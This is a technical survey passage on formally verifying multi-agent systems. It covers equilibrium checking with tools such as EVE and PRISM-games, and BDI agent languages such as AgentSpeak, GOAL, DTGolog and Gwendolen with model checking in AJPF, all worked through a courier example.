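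EVE was also compared with two other tools, PRALINE and MCMAS, on a protocol in which servers exchange updates. With four servers, EVE took 3.5 seconds to answer E-Nash, PRALINE took 548 and MCMAS took 3,258, although MCMAS was the fastest with two or three servers. With seven servers, a model of only 128 states, EVE took 203 seconds to determine whether an equilibrium exists and timed out on both E-Nash and A-Nash. The tools can also give different answers. EVE gives the same answer for any two models that behave identically step by step, whereas PRALINE and MCMAS may find an equilibrium in one and none in the other.

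An LTL goal is either met or not met, so a user has to simplify the payoffs in the bridge example before EVE can check it. Suppose each courier's goal is "I cross at once, without a crash". This goal counts both waiting and crashing as failure, although the original payoffs distinguish them. If both couriers go, neither meets its goal, and neither would meet it by waiting instead. The crash is therefore a Nash equilibrium, and □¬crash fails A-Nash. If each courier's goal is "I never crash", a courier would gain by waiting when the other goes, so the crash is not an equilibrium and □¬crash passes.

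### PRISM-games and randomised strategies

PRISM-games extends the model checker PRISM to concurrent stochastic games, in which several agents act at once and their joint action determines the probabilities of the next state. Its logic combines ATL's group operator with the probability and reward operators used for decision processes. For example, a user can check that a drone reaches its target with probability at least 0.95 whatever the other aircraft do. In the bridge example, the tool can compute that the most the first courier can guarantee itself against any opponent is 6.

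*Equilibria-based Probabilistic Model Checking for Concurrent Stochastic Games* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2018) added properties for agents with separate goals. *Multi-player Equilibria Verification for Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2020) extended them to more than two groups and applied them to cases including a secret-sharing protocol. Unlike A-Nash, these properties concern an equilibrium that is best by some criterion. *Probabilistic Model Checking for Strategic Equilibria-based Decision Making* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2022) describes two criteria. Social welfare maximises the sum of the payoffs, and social fairness minimises the difference between them.

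In the bridge example, these criteria lead to different equilibria. Social welfare is highest in the equilibria where one courier goes, since their total payoff is 16, against 12 for the randomised one, and the couriers do not crash. The randomised equilibrium is the fairest, since it gives both couriers an expected payoff of 6 while the others give one courier 10 and the other 6, but in it the couriers can crash.

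A shared signal can solve this. If both couriers can see a traffic light that picks one of them at random, neither gains by disobeying it, each expects 8, and they never crash. This is a correlated equilibrium, which PRISM-games also supports. The fairness criterion still does not distinguish it from the randomised Nash equilibrium, which is also a correlated equilibrium and equally fair.

Kwiatkowska and colleagues report a similar pattern for three cars at an intersection. In the fairest Nash equilibrium, each car's expected payoff is between −10 and −9, and the reported probabilities imply a collision about once in 500 crossings. With a shared signal, each car's expected payoff is 0.

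These results assume exact transition probabilities. *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (He and Parker, 2026) extends PRISM-games to probabilities known only to lie within an interval. The method adds "nature" as a player that picks the worst values allowed. When two players have opposite goals, this takes about as long as ordinary verification. When players have separate goals, a robust equilibrium must remain an equilibrium for every allowed probability, and such an equilibrium may not exist.

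The bridge example shows why. Suppose that when both couriers go, they collide only with probability p and otherwise get 10 each. A courier that goes when the other goes then earns 10 − 30p on average. If p is 0.1, the average is 7, which is more than waiting earns, so the only equilibrium is for both to go. If p is 0.2, the average is 4, and both going is no longer an equilibrium. A designer who knows only that p lies between 0.1 and 0.2 will find no robust equilibrium.

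### Fixed programs and empty threats

Often one agent's program already exists, and only the other agents can still choose their strategies. Brice, Bruyère and colleagues call the agent with the existing program the leader, and ask whether its strategy guarantees a property against every rational response. In the bridge example, if the leader always goes, the second courier's only rational response is to wait, so they never crash.

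Bruyère and colleagues analysed agents that try to reach targets at the lowest cost. Checking whether a given leader works against every Nash equilibrium response by the other agents is coNP-complete, so a short counterexample can prove that it doesn't. Finding such a leader is EXPTIME-hard with two or more other agents, and it is not known whether any algorithm can always do it. They also consider an environment whose members cooperate, and count a response as rational if no other response is better for one member without being worse for another.

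A Nash equilibrium can depend on a threat that no agent would carry out. Suppose the first courier now moves first and the second sees what it does. If the second's strategy is to go regardless, the first does best to wait, and the two strategies form a Nash equilibrium. But if the first courier did go, the second would rather wait than crash. A subgame-perfect equilibrium must remain a Nash equilibrium after every possible history, which rules out this threat. In the only subgame-perfect equilibrium here, the first courier goes and the second waits.

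In games with chance and a limit on the number of steps, checking whether the agents' strategies are subgame-perfect is probably easier than checking whether they are a Nash equilibrium, even though subgame perfection is the stricter concept. In *Verifying Equilibria in Finite-Horizon Probabilistic Concurrent Game Systems*, Rajasekaran and Vardi (2026) proved that the first problem needs only polynomial memory (PSPACE), whereas the second is EXPTIME-complete. In their games, each agent wants to reach some target state, and its strategy is given as a small machine. The step limit is written in binary, so thirty digits can stand for a billion steps.

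To verify subgame perfection, the checker only has to test whether changing a single action helps at any point, with all later behaviour fixed by the given strategies. A computer can run these tests in parallel. For a Nash equilibrium, the checker has to find the best complete alternative for each agent, and the best choice at one step depends on the best choices at later steps.

In a chapter on the limits of rational verification, Brice identifies another problem with subgame-perfect equilibria, which is that they may not exist in games where agents maximise their long-run average reward. When there are none, every property passes verification because there is no rational response to violate it. In Brice's example, the leader always receives 0, yet its strategy counts as guaranteeing more than 1. Brice calls this the temptation of chaos, because a leader could pass verification by making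 rational behaviour impossible for everyone else.

Brice's fix is to check responses that are as rational as possible. The method finds the smallest ε for which there are strategies under which no agent can ever gain more than ε by deviating, then checks all strategies that meet this standard. In the example, the leader no longer passes for any threshold of 0 or more. The fix changes nothing for Nash equilibria in these games, because such equilibria always exist.

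### Agents that play no equilibrium

Real agents may not play an equilibrium even when one exists. Suppose the couriers have agreed on an equilibrium in which the second courier waits and they never crash, but a fault makes it go one time in twenty. They then crash with probability 0.05, nearly three times the risk in the randomised equilibrium.

Gutierrez and colleagues defend Nash equilibrium only as a natural starting point, and expect similar methods to work for other solution concepts. Nakanishi, Takata and Seki (2024), in *Verification with Common Knowledge of Rationality for Graph Games*, object that Nash equilibrium treats agents as if they knew each other's strategies. Their alternative uses possible worlds, as the logics of belief do, and assigns every agent a strategy in each world. An agent is rational if no other strategy would do at least as well in all the worlds it cannot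 rule out and better in at least one. The verifier then considers every combination of strategies compatible with common knowledge of rationality, meaning that all the agents are rational, all know this, all know that all know it, and so on.

Their agents either win or lose, but the same test works with the bridge's payoffs. A courier that knows only its own choice can rationally go, because the other may be waiting, or wait, because the other may be going. All four combinations are therefore possible, including the crash, so □¬crash fails even without randomised strategies. Nakanishi and colleagues point out that every Nash equilibrium is among the combinations they check, so their test is at least as strict as A-Nash. Their best general algorithm also needs much more computation, unless the model of what agents know must stay small.

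Designers who control all the agents can build an equilibrium instead of assuming one. In *Specification-Guided Learning of Nash Equilibria with High Social Welfare*, Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues (2022) train policies from one temporal specification per agent, starting with the joint policies that satisfy the most agents. A second learning stage tests each joint policy by estimating how much an agent could gain by deviating while all the others punish it. With high probability, any joint policy that passes this test is a Nash equilibrium up to a chosen margin.

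In one example, four cars approach an intersection. The plan with the highest welfare lets three of them achieve their goals while the black car stays put. The algorithm rejects this plan because the black car could slip into a gap between the others, and chooses an equilibrium in which two cars succeed. No car has a reason to deviate from this equilibrium, but a faulty car could still do so. The ATL formula is more useful for handling faults because a courier that waits avoids a crash whatever the other courier does.

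Another reply is to change the game so that agents do not need to predict one another. Suppose two couriers can lift a crate only together. If both help, each gets 10. A courier that helps alone gets 0, and one that refuses gets 6. Both do best if both help, but a courier that thinks the other is equally likely to help or refuse expects 5 from helping and 6 from refusing. Now suppose a device commits each courier to help only if the other has made the same commitment. A courier that commits then gets 10 if the other also commits and 6 if the other refuses, so committing is never worse than refusing.

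*Lean-Verified Handshake* (Ondras, ICML 2026) uses Lean to verify a commitment wrapper of this general kind for agents that cannot read each other's code. Each agent attests "cooperate" or "defect" through the wrapper, and the attestation is binding. Ondras proved that attesting "cooperate" is never worse than attesting "defect" and sometimes better, and that mutual cooperation is the only Nash equilibrium that no other outcome improves on for everyone. The theorems cover stag hunts, which are two-agent games with the same order of payoffs as the crate example, and a class of similar games with more agents.

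The guarantee depends on all agents going through the wrapper and on a trusted oracle that reports truthfully. Lean checks that the conclusions follow if the oracle is truthful, but not that any real oracle is. Ondras proves that one simple oracle meets this condition and gives another that doesn't. The hardware and identity checks a real system would need exist only as a design sketch. A related paper, *Axiom-Audited Trustworthy Formalization of Game-Theoretic Commitment in Lean*, audits the axioms behind all 56 declarations in such a formalisation and treats where outside trust enters as a separate question. The theorems also don't apply to the bridge, which isn't a stag hunt because each courier does best by going while the other waits.

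## From specification logic to executable agent program

In Rao and Georgeff's logic, a designer can write that the courier intends to deliver a parcel and keeps this intention until it believes it has delivered the parcel or no longer believes it can. A computer can't run that formula directly, so someone has to write a program and give reason to think it satisfies the formula.

### Why a BDI specification does not run

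In the logic, the courier believes that the short road is clear if it is clear in every world the courier cannot rule out. A running program has variables and lists in memory, and the logic does not specify which worlds correspond to which memory contents. Two designers could therefore inspect the same program and disagree about what it believes. In *Computationally Grounded Theories of Agency*, Wooldridge (2000) calls a theory of agency computationally grounded if it can be interpreted in terms of a concrete model of computation. Wooldridge argues that without such an interpretation, nobody can claim that the theory expresses properties of real systems.

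Knowledge is fairly easy to ground. The courier knows p if p is true in every reachable state of the program and its surroundings in which the courier's memory is the same as it is now. For example, a courier whose memory holds a single road-sensor reading of "clear" knows that the road is clear if and only if the sensor never shows "clear" on a blocked road. Wooldridge's 1992 doctoral thesis had taken a similar approach, using the histories that a multi-agent system produces as it runs to interpret logics of time and belief.

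Goals and intentions are harder because the courier's memory and sensors determine which states it cannot tell apart, but not which of those states it prefers.

Grounding also does not remove logical omniscience, the assumption that an agent believes everything that follows from its beliefs. Under this assumption, a courier with 20 customers to visit and a table of distances would have a correct belief about which route is shortest. There are about 2.4 quintillion orders in which to visit 20 customers, so a real courier may have to set off without knowing which is best. Under logical omniscience, no program can satisfy the specification "if the courier believes a route is the shortest, it takes that route" in the time available.

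An agent that consulted the logic at every step would also be slow, given the worst-case cost of the decision procedures for BDI logics.

de Boer, Hindriks and colleagues, in *Agent Programming with Declarative Goals*, blame the gap mainly on a mismatch over goals. In the logics, a goal is a state of the world that the agent wants to reach, a "goal-to-be". In most agent programming languages of the time it was a sequence of actions, a "goal-to-do". Khan (2007), in *Agent Programming Languages with Declarative Goals*, explains what a program loses if it has only the second kind. The courier may drive its whole route and leave the parcel on the doorstep, where a thief takes it. The plan has succeeded and the goal has failed. Or a bridge may close, so that the plan fails although another road would still achieve the goal. A program that stores only the plan has no record of why it was carrying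 the plan out, so it can't detect either case.

### Running the specification directly

One response is to make the specification itself the program. Concurrent MetateM, a language that Fisher and Barringer introduced in 1991, does this with temporal logic. Each rule has a condition on the past and a requirement on the present or future, for example:

- if a request has just arrived, then ◇delivered
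- if night has just fallen, then □¬moving.

At each step the interpreter finds the rules whose conditions match the history and builds a next state that meets their requirements. It can postpone a requirement that contains ◇, but keeps a list of those outstanding. Any trace that meets every requirement satisfies the specification by construction, so no separate proof is needed.

The interpreter can make a choice that turns out badly later. If a request arrives in the afternoon and the interpreter postpones the delivery until after dark, the two rules contradict each other, and the interpreter has to go back and choose differently. For propositional rules, an interpreter that can backtrack and that deals with the oldest outstanding requirements first builds a trace that satisfies the rules whenever one exists. But this works only in simulation, because a real courier can't take back a trip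 it has made or a message it has sent.

In *Logic-Based Specification Languages for Intelligent Software Agents*, Mascardi, Martelli and Sterling (2003) compared Concurrent MetateM with five other executable languages. They concluded that most such languages are too inefficient and scale too poorly for anything beyond simple prototypes. They still recommend running these prototypes, because a designer who sees the specification behave oddly can correct it before anyone writes the final program.

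Concurrent MetateM uses its list of outstanding requirements in place of a separate operator for intention. The list records what the agent still has to bring about, but not the means it has chosen. Fisher and Ghidini's version for resource-bounded agents adds beliefs and avoids omniscience by limiting how far an agent reasons.

### Building a program from the specification

Synthesis derives a program from its specification at design time. In 1989 Pnueli and Rosner showed how to take an LTL formula about a system's inputs and outputs and either construct a program that satisfies it whatever the inputs, or establish that no such program exists.

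A formula can be satisfiable without having such a program. "Take the short road now if and only if it will be clear in ten minutes" is true on plenty of traces, but a courier could guarantee it only by seeing into the future. The formula □(request → ◇delivered) also fails if the surroundings can block every road for ever. The designer has to add an assumption:

$$\Box\Diamond\text{clear}\ \rightarrow\ \Box(\text{request}\rightarrow\Diamond\text{delivered})$$

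A program exists that satisfies the formula "if the road is clear again and again, every request leads to a delivery." The assumption about the road needs care, because if the courier could block the road by parking across it, a program that did so would satisfy the formula without delivering anything.

Synthesis from LTL takes doubly exponential time in the worst case, as does the search for equilibria with LTL goals. The resulting program is correct, but it is a table of states and moves in which nothing corresponds to a belief or an intention. To change one of the courier's plans, a designer therefore has to change the formula and run the synthesis again.

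In the 1980s Rosenschein and Kaelbling took a related approach that did include knowledge. Their theory of situated automata uses the grounded definition above, in which a machine's state carries the information p if p is true whenever the machine is in that state. The designer describes in logic what the robot should perceive and achieve, and a compiler turns the description into a circuit. The circuit manipulates no formulas, so it responds within a fixed time, and omniscience is harmless because the circuit doesn't have to derive conclusions at run time. However, the designer has to work out in advance how sensor readings correspond to states of the world. Information in this sense is also always true, so the theory cannot represent a courier that wrongly believes a bridge is open.

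### AgentSpeak(L) and the courier program

Most agent programmers took a third route and wrote programs by hand in languages whose data structures have names like "belief" and "intention". Proving properties of such a program requires the language to have an operational semantics, a set of rules that define exactly how the program's state changes at each step.

Rao published AgentSpeak(L) in 1996 as a language of this kind. Thielscher (2010), in *Integrating Action Calculi and AgentSpeak*, calls it arguably the most influential of the BDI programming languages. A plan has the form

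*event : context ← body*

The event is typically a new goal, which the programmer marks with "+!". The context lists beliefs that must hold for the agent to adopt the plan, and the body lists actions and further goals. The courier needs two plans:

```
+!delivered : clear(short)      <- load ; take(short)
+!delivered : not clear(short)  <- load ; take(long)
```

When someone asks the courier to deliver and it believes that the short road is clear, it loads the parcel and then takes the short road. Otherwise it loads the parcel and takes the long one.

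The state of the program has three parts. The belief base is a set of simple facts such as clear(short). A second set holds the events that await a response. The intentions are stacks of plan bodies that the courier has partly carried out. The interpreter repeats a cycle:

1. It updates the beliefs from the sensors and records any new events.
2. It picks an event, finds a plan whose event matches and whose context is true in the belief base, and adds the plan's body to the intentions.
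3. It picks an intention and carries out the next step.

If that step is an action, the courier performs it. If it is a further goal, the interpreter records a new event together with the rest of the plan, so the courier can resume the plan after dealing with the goal.

Suppose the short road closes while the courier is loading:

| Cycle | Sensors report | Plan selected | Step carried out | Steps left |
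|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a request to deliver | the first | load | take(short) |
| 2 | the short road has closed | none | take(short) | none |

By the second cycle the courier no longer believes that the road is clear, but it drives there anyway, because the interpreter tests the context only when it chooses the plan. A programmer could write a plan that responds to the loss of the belief, but in the basic language a plan body contains only actions and goals, so it cannot cancel an intention already under way.

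A better program puts the choice of road after the loading:

```
+!delivered : true              <- load ; !travelled
+!travelled : clear(short)      <- take(short)
+!travelled : not clear(short)  <- take(long)
```

The interpreter now tests the belief once the parcel is on board. If the courier has several intentions, though, the interpreter may still work on the others between choosing a road and taking it. Thielscher's general version of the cycle lets the interpreter pick any intention at each step, so it can suspend one forever while others remain. The property □(request → ◇delivered) then fails for a courier that always has another intention to pursue, unless the designer adds a fair rule for picking intentions.

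### What AgentSpeak gives up

AgentSpeak's beliefs and intentions are computationally grounded, since anyone can read them from the program's memory, but they are much simpler than those in the logics. The belief base can't record that one of the two roads is closed without specifying which. A negative condition is true when the fact is missing from the belief base, so the courier follows the same plan whether it believes that the road is not clear or has no idea. The logics distinguish these cases as BEL ¬clear and ¬BEL clear, and a designer may well want the courier to look before choosing in the second case.

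Intentions in AgentSpeak persist because nothing removes them. The courier above keeps its intention whatever it comes to believe, whereas a single-minded agent in the BDI logics would drop an intention it no longer believed it could achieve.

Goals carry over least well from the specification logic to the program. In Thielscher's example, an agent on a board of four squares has to find some gold and carry it home. One of its plans for the goal of having the gold applies when the agent is on the same square as the gold. The agent picks up the gold, returns to its home square and drops it there. The interpreter then counts the goal as dealt with, without checking whether the agent still has the gold. The goal is just the name of a procedure, so any proof about what the agent achieves has to come from the actions in the plans.

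AgentSpeak has no theory of what an agent's actions do, so the programmer writes the belief updates into the program by hand. To address this, Thielscher translates an AgentSpeak program into a logic program with two special conditions, one for performing an action and one for knowing a fact. A separate set of axioms describes the actions and their effects. Thielscher proved that this logical reading is correct with respect to the operational semantics, so a designer can combine the same plans with a much richer description of the world. Later BDI languages kept AgentSpeak's general pattern of events, guarded plans and intentions. One of them, Gwendolen, was designed with automatic checking in mind.

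### Goals as states in GOAL

de Boer and colleagues designed the language GOAL to put goals-to-be back into programs. A GOAL agent has a belief base and a goal base, and both contain ordinary logical formulas. Three conditions link them:

- The beliefs are consistent.
- Each goal is consistent, and the agent does not already believe it.
- If a goal implies some other formula, that formula is a goal too, unless the agent already believes it.

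B φ is true if φ follows from the belief base, and G φ is true if φ is in the goal base. Two goals may contradict each other, since the agent can achieve them one after the other. For example, an agent can have one goal to be at home and another to be at the cinema without having the goal of being in both places at once.

The third condition is useful because it lets an agent's goals change with its beliefs. Suppose the courier's goal is "delivered and at the depot", and it starts at the depot. Being at the depot is not a separate goal while the courier believes it is there, but it becomes one once the courier drives off. The condition covers only what a goal implies by itself, not what it implies together with the agent's beliefs, so the dental patient who believes that fillings hurt doesn't acquire pain as a goal.

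A program is a set of rules that each pair a condition on beliefs and goals with one action. A GOAL courier could have three:

- ¬B loaded ∧ G delivered → do(load)
- B loaded ∧ B clear ∧ G delivered → do(short)
- B loaded ∧ ¬B clear ∧ G delivered → do(long)

The agent has no plans and chooses each action afresh, so the courier consults its belief about the road after loading the parcel. After each action, the semantics updates the agent's beliefs and deletes any goal that the agent now believes it has achieved. This is the blind commitment of the BDI logics, but the programmer can override this default with an action for dropping goals. The semantics leaves the order of actions open but requires fairness, meaning that the agent keeps trying every rule.

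### Proving a GOAL program correct

The proof theory is based on Hoare triples. The triple {P} a {Q} means that if P is true and the agent attempts the action a, then Q is true afterwards. If the action is impossible at that moment, nothing changes. The programmer supplies triples that specify how each action changes the agent's beliefs, and the effects on its goals follow from the logic.

The central rule goes from an action to a program rule with condition C:

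$$\frac{\{P\wedge C\}\ a\ \{Q\}\qquad\quad (P\wedge\neg C)\rightarrow Q}{\{P\}\ \ C\rightarrow do(a)\ \ \{Q\}}$$

The left premise covers the case where the condition holds and the agent attempts the action. The right premise covers the case where the condition fails, so the agent does nothing and Q must already be true.

For the courier, let P be "B loaded ∧ B clear ∧ G delivered" and Q be "B delivered". The programmer has supplied the triple {B loaded} short {B delivered}. In the courier's second rule, C is the same formula as P. The left premise follows from the supplied triple, because P includes B loaded. The right premise is true because P and ¬P can't both hold. Hence

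$$\{P\}\ \ C\rightarrow do(\text{short})\ \ \{\mathrm{B}\,\text{delivered}\}$$

The other two rules do nothing while P holds, because one requires that the parcel is not loaded and the other that the courier does not believe the road is clear. By a theorem of de Boer and colleagues, P then *ensures* Q, which means that P stays true until Q becomes true, and that Q does become true. The theorem requires that every rule preserves P or brings about Q, and that at least one rule always brings about Q. Fairness guarantees that the agent eventually tries that rule. A designer chains such steps together to get from the initial state to the goal, without reasoning about whole traces.

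de Boer and colleagues proved the system of triples sound and complete, on the assumption that the programmer's triples for belief updates are complete. In their summary of the system, though, P and Q have changed places in the right premise. With that version a designer could take P to be "true" and derive that a courier with no parcel, having done nothing, believes that it has delivered one.

### An error in the shopping agent

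The main example of de Boer and colleagues is an agent that buys two books online, and they present it as proved correct. Its four rules are, in words:

1. On the home page or the cart page, if you want a book, go to the shop's main page.
2. On the main page, if you want a book that is not in the cart, search for it.
3. On the page of a book you want, put it in the cart, which opens the cart page.
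4. If a book you want is in the cart, pay, which is possible only on the cart page.

The proof has seven *ensures* steps. de Boer and colleagues discuss the first in detail and leave the others to the reader, but the seventh fails. It should take the agent from the cart page, with the last book in the cart, to having bought both books. But the first rule also applies on the cart page, because the agent still has a goal to buy a book, and this rule takes it back to the main page. If both books are in the cart by then, the agent is stuck. It has nothing left to search for, it can't pay from the main page, and no rule leads back to the cart. Fairness doesn't help, since trying to pay on the wrong page changes nothing.

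Adding "that is not in the cart" to the first rule repairs the program. With a full cart, the agent can then only pay.

In *Towards Verifying GOAL Agents in Isabelle/HOL*, Jensen (2021) began to embed the GOAL proof theory in the proof assistant Isabelle, arguing that the reliability of a verification method shouldn't rest on tests. Jensen (2022) extended the formalisation in *Machine-checked Verification of Cognitive Agents*.

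### From GOAL code to GOAL logic

Real GOAL programs contain more than the rules of the theory. Jensen's *Towards Verifying a Blocks World for Teams GOAL Agent* shows how to translate one into the logic. The agent must fetch a red block from another room and bring it to a drop zone. The code states no effect for the action of going to a room, because a GOAL agent is supposed to learn what happened through its sensors. A separate part of the program adds the belief that the agent is in a room when it perceives the room. To get a triple for the action, Jensen has the programmer label this part with the action that causes the perception, then merges it with that action.

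This works only under the strong assumptions that the agent is the only thing that changes the world, each action has one possible outcome, actions take no time, and the agent knows the whole initial state. The block agent would normally discover a block on entering the block's room, so Jensen had to write the block's position into the agent's initial beliefs. Jensen had not fully automated the translation, and attributes this to the proof theory's lack of any model of the environment.

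The GOAL courier's proof has the same weakness. The triple {B loaded} short {B delivered} rules out a crash. The road also cannot close on its own while the courier is loading, because only the courier's actions change its beliefs.

The theory also assumes that actions are scheduled fairly, whereas GOAL by default takes the first rule that applies, which can starve the rules below it. With that default, the uncorrected shopping agent would get stuck on every run, because the rule for leaving the cart page comes before the rule for paying. Jensen's block agent avoids the issue because at most one of its rules applies at a time.

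Compared with the full logics, GOAL gives up statements that combine attitudes. B and G apply only to plain facts, so an agent can't have the goal of finding out whether the road is clear, or a belief about what another courier believes. The theory has no plans, and no intentions beyond the goals themselves. De Boer and colleagues explain that an agent with longer plans would have to keep track of which goals it is already pursuing, and they leave the semantics of such a language open. Agents are still omniscient, because B φ covers everything that follows from the belief base, but de Boer and colleagues expect that an implementation may have to restrict this reasoning. The GOAL project distributes a language that queries its belief base in the style of the logic programming language Prolog. A variant called vGOAL is aimed at automatic checking.

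### Decision-theoretic Golog

AgentSpeak and GOAL both leave out numerical values for outcomes. The courier's rule "take the short road if it is clear" is sensible if a crash is worth −20 but a mistake if it is worth −50, so the programmer has to work out beforehand whether to use it. In *Decision-Theoretic, High-level Agent Programming in the Situation Calculus*, Boutilier, Reiter and colleagues let the programmer leave such decisions to the interpreter.

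DTGolog extends Golog, which is based on a logic of action called the situation calculus. In this logic, a situation is the sequence of actions performed so far. Axioms specify when each action is possible and how it changes each fact. A Golog program combines actions using sequences, tests, loops and procedures. It may also leave choices open, as in "short | long", which means "take either road".

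Golog defines the meaning of a program by a formula Do(δ, s, s′), which states that the program δ, started in situation s, can end in situation s′. For an open choice, Mascardi and colleagues give the definition

$$Do(\delta_1\mid\delta_2,\,s,\,s')\ =\ Do(\delta_1,s,s')\ \vee\ Do(\delta_2,s,s')$$

To run a program, the interpreter proves from the axioms that some final situation exists, and the proof yields the actions to perform. The program is already a statement in logic, so one can prove its properties without translating it first. This kind of Golog controlled a museum tour-guide robot, scheduling more than 2,400 exhibits. But the interpreter accepts any choice that lets the program finish and does not rank those choices.

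DTGolog adds probabilities and rewards. When the agent performs an uncertain action, "nature" picks one of several definite outcomes. In an example from Boutilier and colleagues, an office robot that sets off for a room arrives with probability 0.9 and otherwise ends up in the hall. Each outcome has a condition the robot can test to tell whether it occurred, such as whether the robot is now in the hall. Rewards can depend on time, so that the robot earns more by arriving early.

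The courier's program becomes

*load ; (short | long)*

The interpreter treats the program as a Markov decision process in which the only decision is the one the programmer left open, and chooses the road with the higher expected reward. The programmer does not have to rewrite the program when the estimated penalty for a crash changes.

Boutilier and colleagues describe a program as a partial policy, or as advice to a planner. The advice matters because full planning quickly becomes intractable. Suppose the courier has ten parcels and a choice of two roads for each. If the programmer fixes the order of the deliveries, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of roads. If the order is open as well, there are about 3.7 billion plans. A DTGolog program can leave every choice open, which amounts to ordinary planning, or leave none open. A mixture worked best in Boutilier and colleagues' mail-delivery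 robot. Ferrein and Lakemeyer's *Logic-based Robot Control in Highly Dynamic Domains* describes Readylog, a later dialect they used for robot footballers and service robots.

DTGolog's interpreter maximises expected reward only among the runs that the program allows, so the result may not be the best policy overall. For example, if the program for the −50 courier is "load ; short", the courier takes the short road, for an expected reward of 4.

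DTGolog has no operators for belief, desire or intention. Rewards take the place of desires, and the remaining program steps serve as intentions. The robot can be unsure what its next action will lead to, but once it has tested the relevant conditions, it knows what has happened. DTGolog has no direct counterpart to the BDI courier that can't tell whether the road is clear. Its interpreter compares only expected rewards, so it can't keep the risk of a crash below 0.05 by choosing randomly between the roads.

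However, a program's limits are useful for verification. Every policy the interpreter can choose is a way of running the program, so if a safety property holds on all the program's runs, it holds whatever the rewards are. For "load ; long", □¬crash is true whatever value the designer gives a crash, provided that the long road is free of crashes. The −20 courier gives up one unit of expected reward for that guarantee.

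## Model checking the agent program

A reader can find the fault in the courier's first AgentSpeak program by working through two cycles by hand. A program with dozens of plans and several agents has too many possible runs to check this way, but a program model checker can explore them automatically. It executes the agent program, returns to each point where events could have gone differently, and executes the program again from there. Because it runs the program itself, nobody has to write a separate model that might differ from the code.

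### From AgentSpeak to SPIN

The first tools needed a model of the agent program. In 2003 Bordini, Fisher and others translated a restricted version of AgentSpeak into Promela, the input language of the model checker SPIN. They also checked AgentSpeak programs with Java PathFinder (JPF), a NASA model checker for Java programs. Promela has no belief bases or stacks of half-finished plans, so the translation had to encode both using simpler data structures.

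*Model checking agent programming languages* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2011) describes such translations as tedious and error-prone to write, and the resulting models as very difficult to understand. Each additional agent language would also need its own translation. *Model Checking of vGOAL* (Yang and Holvoet, 2024) adds that the SPIN results apply to an abstract version of the system and not to the real implementation.

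### The Agent Infrastructure Layer and AJPF

Dennis and colleagues started from the interpreter instead. Their Agent Infrastructure Layer (AIL) is a library of Java classes for building interpreters for BDI languages. It provides Java data structures for belief bases, plan libraries and intentions, and rules for the steps of a reasoning cycle. A developer adds a language by selecting and adapting these rules to match its operational semantics. An interpreter for GOAL took about two weeks to write. Gwendolen, the language used in their case studies, developed from the early design work on AIL.

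AJPF (Agent JPF) extends JPF to check programs running in these interpreters. JPF executes compiled Java and can save a state and return to it. When either of two agents could act next, or the sensors could give different readings, JPF tries one possibility and then returns to try the others. When it reaches a state it has seen before, it backtracks.

As is usual for LTL, AJPF runs an automaton for the negated property alongside the program and reports any path that the automaton accepts. *The MCAPL Framework Manual 2024* (Dennis, 2024), which covers the package containing AIL and AJPF, explains how to record the choices along such a path and replay them in the ordinary interpreter.

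### The property language

AJPF's properties are LTL formulas with extra operators for agents:

$$\varphi ::= B(ag,f)\mid G(ag,f)\mid I(ag,f)\mid ID(ag,f)\mid A(ag,f)\mid P(f)\mid \varphi\vee\varphi\mid\neg\varphi\mid\varphi\,\mathsf{U}\,\varphi\mid\varphi\,\mathsf{R}\,\varphi$$

Here *ag* is the name of an agent and *f* is a simple fact or action, such as clear(short). For a Gwendolen agent the new operators have these truth conditions:

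| Formula | True when |
|---|---|
| B(ag, f) | f is in the belief base or follows from it by the agent's reasoning rules |
| G(ag, f) | f is one of the agent's goals |
| I(ag, f) | f is a goal and the agent has selected a plan for it |
| ID(ag, f) | the action f is waiting in one of the agent's intentions |
| A(ag, f) | the last action that changed the environment was f, performed by ag |
| P(f) | f is perceptible in the environment, whether or not an agent has noticed |

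U means "until", as before. The formula p R q ("p releases q") means that q stays true up to and including the first moment when p is true, or forever if p never is. The paper and the manual print a definition of R with the two sides swapped, but the tool's output follows the standard meaning. □ and ◇ are derived from these operators.

These operators are computationally grounded. To check whether the courier believes the short road is clear, AJPF queries the courier's belief base with the interpreter's own procedure. The agent isn't logically omniscient in the strong sense, because it believes only what its rules can derive from its belief base.

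The operators are also shallow, meaning that the automaton treats B(courier, clear(short)) as a single yes-or-no fact. AJPF therefore can't express one courier's beliefs about another's beliefs. Temporal operators can't appear inside B, G or I either, so no formula states that the courier believes it will eventually deliver. The rule for single-minded commitment depends on a belief of that kind, BEL(optional ◇p), and is out of reach. A version of blind commitment does fit, with a goal in place of the intention:

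$$\Box\big(G(\text{courier},\text{delivered})\rightarrow (G(\text{courier},\text{delivered})\ \mathsf{U}\ B(\text{courier},\text{delivered}))\big)$$

The language has no operator for "at the next step", partly because it is often unclear what counts as one step of a BDI program. It also has no operators for probability or for what a group of agents could enforce.

### Checking the courier

In Gwendolen, the courier's first program reads:

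```
+!delivered [perform] : {B clear(short)}  <- load, take(short);
+!delivered [perform] : {~B clear(short)} <- load, take(long);
```

The label "perform" marks a goal that the agent drops once the plan has run, as in AgentSpeak. Gwendolen also has "achieve" goals. After running a plan for an achieve goal, the agent checks whether it now believes the goal and, if it doesn't, looks for a plan again.

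The requirement is that whenever the courier takes the short route, it believes the route is clear:

$$\Box\big(A(\text{courier},\text{take(short)})\rightarrow B(\text{courier},\text{clear(short)})\big)$$

In each cycle, a Gwendolen agent selects an intention, finds a plan if the intention needs one, carries out the next step, and then reads its sensors and messages. By default AJPF evaluates the property after every cycle. Suppose that the short road may open or close after any action, and that the interpreter uses AIL's simplest rule for perception, which removes any perceived belief that the sensors no longer report. The search then finds this run:

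| Cycle | Step carried out | Sensors then report | A(take(short)) | B(clear(short)) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | adopt the goal | short road clear | false | true |
| 2 | load | short road closed | false | false |
| 3 | take(short) | short road closed | true | false |

Gwendolen, like AgentSpeak, tests a plan's condition only when it selects the plan, so the third cycle violates the property.

The repair is also the same as in AgentSpeak:

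```
+!delivered [perform] : {True}            <- load, +!travelled [perform];
+!travelled [perform] : {B clear(short)}  <- take(short);
+!travelled [perform] : {~B clear(short)} <- take(long);
```

Gwendolen selects a plan and carries out its first step in the same cycle, so no new sensor reading or other intention can come between the test and the departure.

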